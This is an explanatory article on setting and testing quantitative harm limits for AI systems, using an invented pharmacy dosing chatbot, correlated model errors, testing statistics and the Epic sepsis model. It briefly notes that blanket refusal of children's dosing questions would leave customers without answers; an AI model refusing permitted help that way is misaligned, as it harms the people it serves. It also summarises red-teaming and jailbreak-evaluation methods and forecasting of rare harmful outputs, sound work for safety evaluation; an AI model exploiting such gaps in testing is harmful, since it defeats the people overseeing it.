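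The two verdicts differ because safety integrity levels (SILs) measure failures of a function, while the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts deaths per person. An hourly failure rate suits a boiler or a press. But a chatbot that takes twice as many questions an hour will give twice as many wrong answers at the same accuracy, so it makes more sense to limit the error rate per answer and cap the total number of wrong answers each month.

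The bands also assume that engineers can justify a failure rate, which is much harder for a trained model than for a relay. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the standard's third edition, sorts AI software into three classes. It covers the first class and covers the second only with extra requirements. It mentions only the hardware that runs the software for the third. It leaves each industry to choose the level its risks require. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the edition's expected publication date.

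### A good average with a bad group in it

An average can meet any of these limits while one group of people bears most of the harm. Over ten months the pharmacy's chatbot answers a million questions and gives ten dangerous answers, exactly on its limit. Suppose they fall like this:

| Questions about | Number of questions | Dangerous answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small children | 20,000 | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |
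| Everyone else | 980,000 | 2 | 1 in 490,000 |
| All patients | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The harm rate for small children is 40 times the limit, and it could be higher without pushing the average over the limit. If nobody else came to any harm, a group's rate could reach the limit divided by the group's share of questions. Small children account for 2% of questions, so their rate could reach 50 times the limit, or one in 2,000.

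HSE describes a real case of this from the late 1990s, when the public's average yearly risk of dying from gas use was one in 1,510,000. Some landlords skipped cheap safety checks on heaters, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE gave this concern more weight than the low average, and responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

The pharmacy can apply its limit separately to each group identified in the hazard analysis, such as small children and people with kidney disease. Few questions will involve a small group, so the pharmacy will need far more tests to show that the rate is low for that group.

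### Who should choose

HSE sorts regulators' criteria into three types and identifies a drawback of each. A limit that protects everyone equally may lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant. HSE's framework combines all three, setting an absolute limit on risk and weighing costs against benefits below it.

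The choice between them is partly a choice of values, so technical expertise alone can't settle it. When HSE wrote its framework, Britain used two committees to set limits on hazardous substances in workplace air. One assessed the scientific evidence, and the other weighed health against cost where no safe level was achievable. Both included employers and employees, and proposals then went to public consultation. Consultation can produce a stricter rule than the death rate alone would suggest. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

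A similar division would suit the pharmacy. The developer can estimate how often the model errs, and the pharmacy can estimate what the safeguards would cost. But both make money from the chatbot while patients bear the risk, so patients and a health regulator should have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

### Limits in frontier developers' frameworks

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models largely choose their own limits and publish them in safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

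*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Unlike the pharmacy's limit, none of the frameworks set an acceptable probability for a stated harm.

| Developer | Limit or standard in the framework | Vague or missing |
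|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The probability it would accept |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | The probability; any limit for loss of control |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | The probability; what "moderate" remaining risk means |
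| Google DeepMind | Capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Misusers "highly unlikely" to get consistent, substantial help towards catastrophe | The probability; the equivalent for its next safety level |

Several frameworks require action when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone planning an attack, but they don't define how much is meaningful. None sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI has a rare numerical threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. It applies when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Stelling and colleagues also found no documented process for setting the acceptable risk, and almost no sign that companies had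 asked outsiders about it.

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody has data on how often AI causes catastrophes, but regulators have set limits for other rare disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has one for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site, based on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at Canvey Island. Engineers could estimate that risk better than AI developers can estimate theirs, because they understood how tanks and pipes fail. Still, if an AI company stated even a rough acceptable probability, outsiders could notice if the company later relaxed it.

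Such relaxation is a real possibility. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks contained clauses that let the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practice. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer released something equally dangerous without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This is the "no worse than before" test with a rival as the baseline. If every developer used it, standards could fall step by step without anyone deciding that a higher risk was acceptable. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds that the final version omitted, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber-attacks.

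The scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment.

### Remove the hazard, contain it, warn people

Once there is a limit, engineers try first to remove the hazard, then to contain it, and only then rely on warnings. British rules on hazardous substances follow much the same order. An employer must avoid the substance or substitute a safer one, failing that must contain or extract it, and may depend on masks and gloves only as a last resort. The safeguards that depend on the fewest things going right come first. Removing a substance protects workers from it whatever they do, but a mask works only if every worker wears it properly on every shift.

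The pharmacy could remove the hazard by never letting the model write a dose for a small child and having the chatbot display the approved text for that medicine and age instead. The check and the hold contain the hazard. A line telling customers to read the leaflet is a warning, the weakest of the three, because a worried parent may not read it. Having a pharmacist approve every answer also depends on people, who tend to stop looking closely when nearly every answer is right.

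Removing one hazard can increase another. HSE warns that banning one solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one. If the chatbot refused all questions about children, some parents would guess the answer. Refusing would also add to a hazard already listed in the hazard analysis, that a customer needs a pharmacist's answer and doesn't get one.

### Why engineers prefer a simple check

It is usually easier to put a simple safeguard between the model and the customer than to meet the pharmacy's limit with the model alone. The model drafts one dangerous dose in 1,000, so without a safeguard the developer would have to make such doses 100 times rarer, prove it with a very large number of tests, and repeat those tests after each round of retraining. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes the safeguard approach, in which safety functions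 without AI protect equipment that AI controls.

A simple check needs simple input. If the model writes free text, the check has to interpret instructions such as "half a tablet morning and night, but skip the evening one if she's sleepy", which is nearly as hard as writing them. The developer can avoid this by having the model fill in fields for the medicine, the amount and the interval. The check compares the fields with the dose table, and a fixed template turns them into the sentence the customer reads.

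Engineers can then verify the check almost exhaustively. With 2,000 medicines and five age bands, the table has 10,000 limits. A program can try a dose just below, exactly at and just above each limit, which takes 30,000 tests and probably a few minutes. Engineers can't list every question customers might ask the model in the same way. The developer can also replace the model without verifying the check again, as long as the fields stay the same. The tests don't show that the limits are right. They also don't show that the check covers every hazard, since the check that tested two paracetamol products separately would have passed all 30,000.

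### When the draft and the check fail together

The fault tree's estimate of one dangerous answer a month just meets the limit, but it depends on the check missing only one wrong draft in 100, as it did with planted errors. If the check shares some of the model's mistakes, it may miss one in ten drafts with real errors, which would let through ten dangerous answers a month.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how little overlap this takes. Here *p*₁ is the probability that the draft is wrong, *p*₂ is the probability that the check would miss a wrong dose on a randomly chosen question, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures:

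P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the result for independent failures, and the second is the amount that shared failures add. For the pharmacy, *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.01, so the first term is 0.00001 and the square root is about 0.003.

| Share of the model's wrong drafts that the check misses | Correlation *ρ* | Dangerous answers a month |
|---|---|---|
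| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03 | 10 |
| All | 0.31 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.03, which would look negligible in most studies, multiplies the harm by ten here because two rare failures would so seldom coincide if they were independent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Many developers use a second language model as the check, which makes this problem more likely. Models learn from much of the same text, and some share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Developers therefore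 can't rely on a different supplier to make the check independent. For example, one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models carried only as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagree about such items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

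Even measured correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all of the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and a few of the 17 might be grading errors, since Chen had already corrected one grading program that misread long-winded answers. Still, voting among the models could not have given a correct answer to any problem they all got wrong.

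The obvious remedy is to use a model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models, reading the models' internal activity to see which false statements they accepted. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models erred often, so about half of the joint errors would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. In the pharmacy, nearly all the joint errors come from correlation, so using different families might help more. But in the fairest comparison between families, the joint errors due to correlation fell by only about a fifth. The same reduction would cut the pharmacy's dangerous answers from ten a month to about eight.

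A check that doesn't use a language model is more promising, provided it draws on different sources from the model. The pharmacy should build the dose table from the regulator's approved doses, never from the leaflets the model learned from. It should also collect drafts the model actually got wrong, have a pharmacist confirm the errors, and measure how many the check misses. If the check still misses one in ten, the pharmacy needs a model that drafts a dangerous dose only once in 10,000, or it must stop the model from writing doses for the medicines where most of the errors occur.

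## Working out how many tests a claim needs

The pharmacy's limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000 is of little use until somebody tests the chatbot against it. A developer who asks 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers has learned very little, because a chatbot that gives them at ten times the limit would also produce none about 90% of the time. The rarer the harm, the more tests it takes to tell a good system from a bad one.

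### The rule of three

Let *p* be the harm rate, here the share of answers that are dangerous. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the harm rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

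*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Here, 95% confidence means that if the harm rate were 3/*n* or higher, all *n* tests would come back clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system meets its limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

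A failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests. If the tester allows one failure, the left-hand side needs a second term for the *n* ways in which exactly one answer can be dangerous:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is *p* ≈ 4.75/*n*, so one failure raises the number of tests by more than half.

| Claim: harm rate below | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
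|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million | 6.3 million |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Suppose she plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and decides to carry on to 4,750. A system with a harm rate of exactly one in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the count restarts at zero because the earlier tests were of a different model.

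A system's harm rate also needs to be far below its limit for the system to have a good chance of passing. In the fault tree, the invented chatbot's rate was exactly one dangerous answer in 100,000. At that rate, it would give three dangerous answers on average in 300,000 questions, and it would pass, by giving none, only 5% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a harm rate of about one in 2.8 million.

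All these figures are valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, which no calculation can establish. Tests often aren't independent because test writers produce many versions of the same question. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose the pharmacy's 300,000 tests consist of 30,000 questions, each worded ten ways, with a correlation of 0.1. They are equivalent to about 158,000 independent tests, so a clean result supports a claim of only about one in 53,000. The correction is approximate, but correlation between the versions always weakens a clean result.

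Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the total number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

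### Testing the whole chatbot or testing its parts

The pharmacy can test its chatbot end to end by asking questions and checking what the customer would see. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 then takes about 300,000 answers without a failure, which is as many questions as customers ask in three months. If a pharmacist takes a minute to mark each answer, the marking takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

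That supports the claim for the average customer. Making the same claim for small children requires 300,000 questions about them, and such questions make up 2% of the total. The pharmacy's customers would take more than twelve years to ask that many, so the developer would have to write most of them.

Testing the model and the check separately appears to take far fewer tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 drafts without a dangerous dose support a claim that the model drafts one less than once in 1,000. If the check stops 300 out of 300 dangerous drafts, the pharmacy can claim that the check misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 100,000 from 3,300 tests.

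Multiplying the two limits could lower confidence in the result from 95% to as little as 90%, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To get back to 95%, the pharmacy would need 97.5% confidence in each limit, which takes about 3,700 questions and 370 dangerous drafts.

More importantly, the 300 dangerous drafts must be a fair sample of this model's own errors. A tester can make up errors with little effort, but the check may catch them more easily than real ones, as with the planted errors in the pharmacy's earlier trial.

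Collecting real errors takes a lot of reading. If the model drafts one dangerous dose in 1,000, somebody has to read about 300,000 drafts to find 300 of them, so most of the saving disappears. The pharmacy can't take them from the drafts that the check held back, because the check has already caught all of those. It could save up errors during a trial in which pharmacists read every draft, and reuse them whenever the developer changes the check. A new model would probably make different errors, so the pharmacy would have to collect new ones. The model would also have to improve before the first part of the test, because at one dangerous draft in 1,000 it would probably fail a test that allows none in 3,000.

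Skipping this work and assuming that the parts fail independently can lead engineers to badly underestimate how often a system fails. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers three versions of a control program, written by separate teams, whose outputs go to a vote. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

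Experiments give good reason to doubt independence. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions share no mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that another version may fail too. A question about a child with kidney disease who already takes two other medicines might be hard for both the pharmacy's model and its check.

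### Limits that engineers found in the 1990s

Aircraft makers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system built to that standard.

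Nobody can directly test whether a system has an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Engineers hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating from the improvement they saw as they fixed bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard once 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Debugging removes the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the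 faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that, apparently, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time again.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made the same argument for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

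This assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers and some deaths occur, showing that they are safer takes about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet, and the test still has only a 50% chance of success. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety" before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a claim about injuries would need only a few million miles without one.

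A chatbot is in some ways easier to test, because its limit applies to each answer and a computer can produce answers without waiting for customers. Butler and Finelli allow for this, noting that a system that receives one input a day would need little more than a year of testing to meet the aircraft standard if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, but warn that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides which outputs are correct. If the pharmacy replaced its human markers with a program that used the check's own dose table, the program would mark every answer that repeated an error in the table as correct.

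How far testing can verify software's reliability depends on the system, the available evidence and the tester's budget. People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but the two say they never set one.

### What earlier evidence adds

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian statistics also uses what the tester knew before the first test. The tester states a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible harm rates, and updates it with the results.

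Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with a prior representing no knowledge of a system's reliability, a system that has run for time *t*₀ without failure has a *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) chance of running for a further time *t* without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but most of that conclusion may already have been in the prior. In another of their examples, an engineer wants to believe, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must already believe before the test that the chance is about 46%. A good record also helps less than developers might hope. If a company's method has produced ten safe products out of ten, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the eleventh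 will be safe is 11/12, or about 92%.

The practical difficulty is that nobody can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible harm rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only the probability *θ* that the system already meets a strict engineering goal *ε*. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion. For clean tests and 95% confidence that the harm rate is below *p*, their result simplifies to approximately

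*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The table applies it to a car and to the invented chatbot, with a goal 100 times stricter than the limit in each case.

| Belief before testing that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death | Chatbot answers without a dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
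| None used (rule of three) | 275 million | 300,000 |

Strong earlier evidence therefore cuts the number of tests needed by about three-quarters, while weak earlier evidence increases it. The rule of three happens to match a prior belief of about 50%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety component could justify a prior belief as high as 90% if engineers have verified it by conventional methods. This gives the pharmacy's dose check an advantage, provided somebody has also verified the dose table.

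A cautious prior greatly increases the testing needed after a failure. To claim a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor who started with the 90% belief needs 3.9 billion miles, while one who treated all death rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

The method can also apply evidence from one version of a system to the next. Suppose a carmaker updates the software of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the maker is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a comparison for the new one. AI developers who update a model every few weeks routinely rely on this kind of comparison,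 usually without quantifying it.

Nobody has a standard way to choose the prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on assisted and automated driving, finds no agreed method for turning engineers' knowledge into a prior without adding unmeasurable uncertainty. A developer who wants to release a product has an incentive to choose 90%, so an independent tester should at least check how the answer changes at 50%.

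### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur approaches the problem through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. One hypothesis gives the model a certain harm rate, and the other gives it half that rate. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If *p* is the higher rate, the ratio for a clean result is

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))⁵²⁰

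If the higher rate is one in 100, the ratio is 0.07. A clean result is then about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is substantial evidence that the model tested is the safer one. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result hardly distinguishes the two. The table shows how a clean result changes the beliefs of a tester who starts out thinking both hypotheses equally likely.

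| Hypotheses compared | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |

The 13% means that the tester is now more confident in the model, despite finding a harmful answer. A model with a harm rate of one in 100 would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would give between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one.

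In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about one in 750, and weaker evidence when it is below that. At the pharmacy's limit of one in 100,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. The rate at which the two results are equally strong evidence falls as the test grows, and with 100,000 prompts it is about one in 144,000.

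Kaur separates this from the question of whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. One reproducible failure, however rare, nearly settles that question, but a test of any feasible size that finds no failures provides almost no evidence about it.

The number of tests also depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator should require a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is one in 100 and about 92,000 when it is one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public benchmarks reviewed had 2,100 prompts, and Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are big enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

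Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more tests. If the old model has a harm rate of one in 100 and the new one has half that, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If a developer reports after a few hundred prompts that an update halved the harm rate, the difference may be due to chance.

### Searching for rare failures and extrapolating to them

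Random questions are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so testers often run red-team campaigns, in which people or programs try to provoke the harm and adjust each attempt to the last response. Kaur shows that the value of a failed campaign depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, failure cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and testers need a model known to have the fault to measure the real ones.

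A campaign of 100 prompts counts as one test because each prompt depends on the response to the previous one. The tester therefore can't use 100 as the number of tests in the rule of three. A second test requires starting again with different people or a different random seed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict failures in a much larger number of uses. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same question, so every question has its own probability of producing the harmful output, even if the first response was harmless. The method estimates this probability for each test question, then extends the trend among the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a larger set of questions.

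The trend is a power law. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that the worst question expected among *n* produces a dangerous answer, then −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose, to simplify, that the pharmacy uses two points instead of ten, and that *Q*(100) is one in a million and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in *n*.

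| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who had seen only harmless answers to 1,000 questions would learn from this that a month of customer questions will probably include one with a serious chance of getting a harmful answer.

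Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query's risk, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer of trouble, but it is too rough to show that the pharmacy's chatbot meets its limit.

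The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it would break this assumption. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, which would take the pharmacy from 1,000 test questions to ten months of customer questions. They expect the trend to continue beyond that but haven't checked. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which questions happened to be in the test.

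Most of their results concern the probability that the model produces one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model. Real harm can be worded in many ways, so in a smaller trial they sampled responses repeatedly and counted those that contained a telltale word. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but the trial needed at least 100 responses to each query. For the pharmacy, 1,000 questions would mean marking at least 100,000 answers.

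*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. It samples from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, and weights each response by how much less likely the original was to give it. If the copy gives a harmful response one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those responses, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. Each estimate applies to one query, and the researchers found that an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

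The same technique might supply the dangerous drafts the pharmacy needs to test its check. The developer could make a copy of the model that gets doses wrong more often, then weight each wrong draft by how likely the real model is to write it. None of these studies tried this on medicine doses, and it requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but the pharmacy probably doesn't.

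Jones and colleagues explain that a search without such weights can mislead by finding a failure so rare that no customer will ever meet it, or by missing a common one because the searcher tried the wrong questions. A developer can use the failures a search finds to repair the system, but can't use their number in the rule of three, because the searcher chose the questions for their chance of causing harm.

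## What a passed test leaves unproved

Suppose the invented pharmacy's chatbot passes its test of 300,000 questions without a dangerous answer, and the developer then sells it to a children's clinic. Only the 6,000 or so test questions about small children are of much use to the clinic, and they support a limit of one dangerous answer in 2,000, which is 50 times looser than the advertised limit.

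Kaur points out that passing a test sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless there is reason to think that real questions resemble the test questions. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. The requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Some of that gap is deliberate, because testers write such requests to imitate attackers, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But adding thousands more requests of the same kind would not make the test more like ordinary use.

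### Different patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample would not explain poor predictions.

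Epic measured how often its sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50%, and Epic reported 76% to 83%. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

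The counts look worse than the percentage. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time, so only about one alert in 38 might have led to faster treatment. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms, but raising the threshold would also make the model miss more cases.

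The two teams had defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, which hospitals do inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients had any treatment or medical tests.

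The model's performance depended on the patients as well as the definition. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports on a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three outside studies and gives a combined figure of 65%, with far more variation between hospitals than chance would produce. Individual results ranged from 47%, worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known how well the model would work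 there from any single figure, whether Epic's or Michigan's.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own patients and on a clinical definition of sepsis. The changes seem to have improved its predictions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 83% to 86%.

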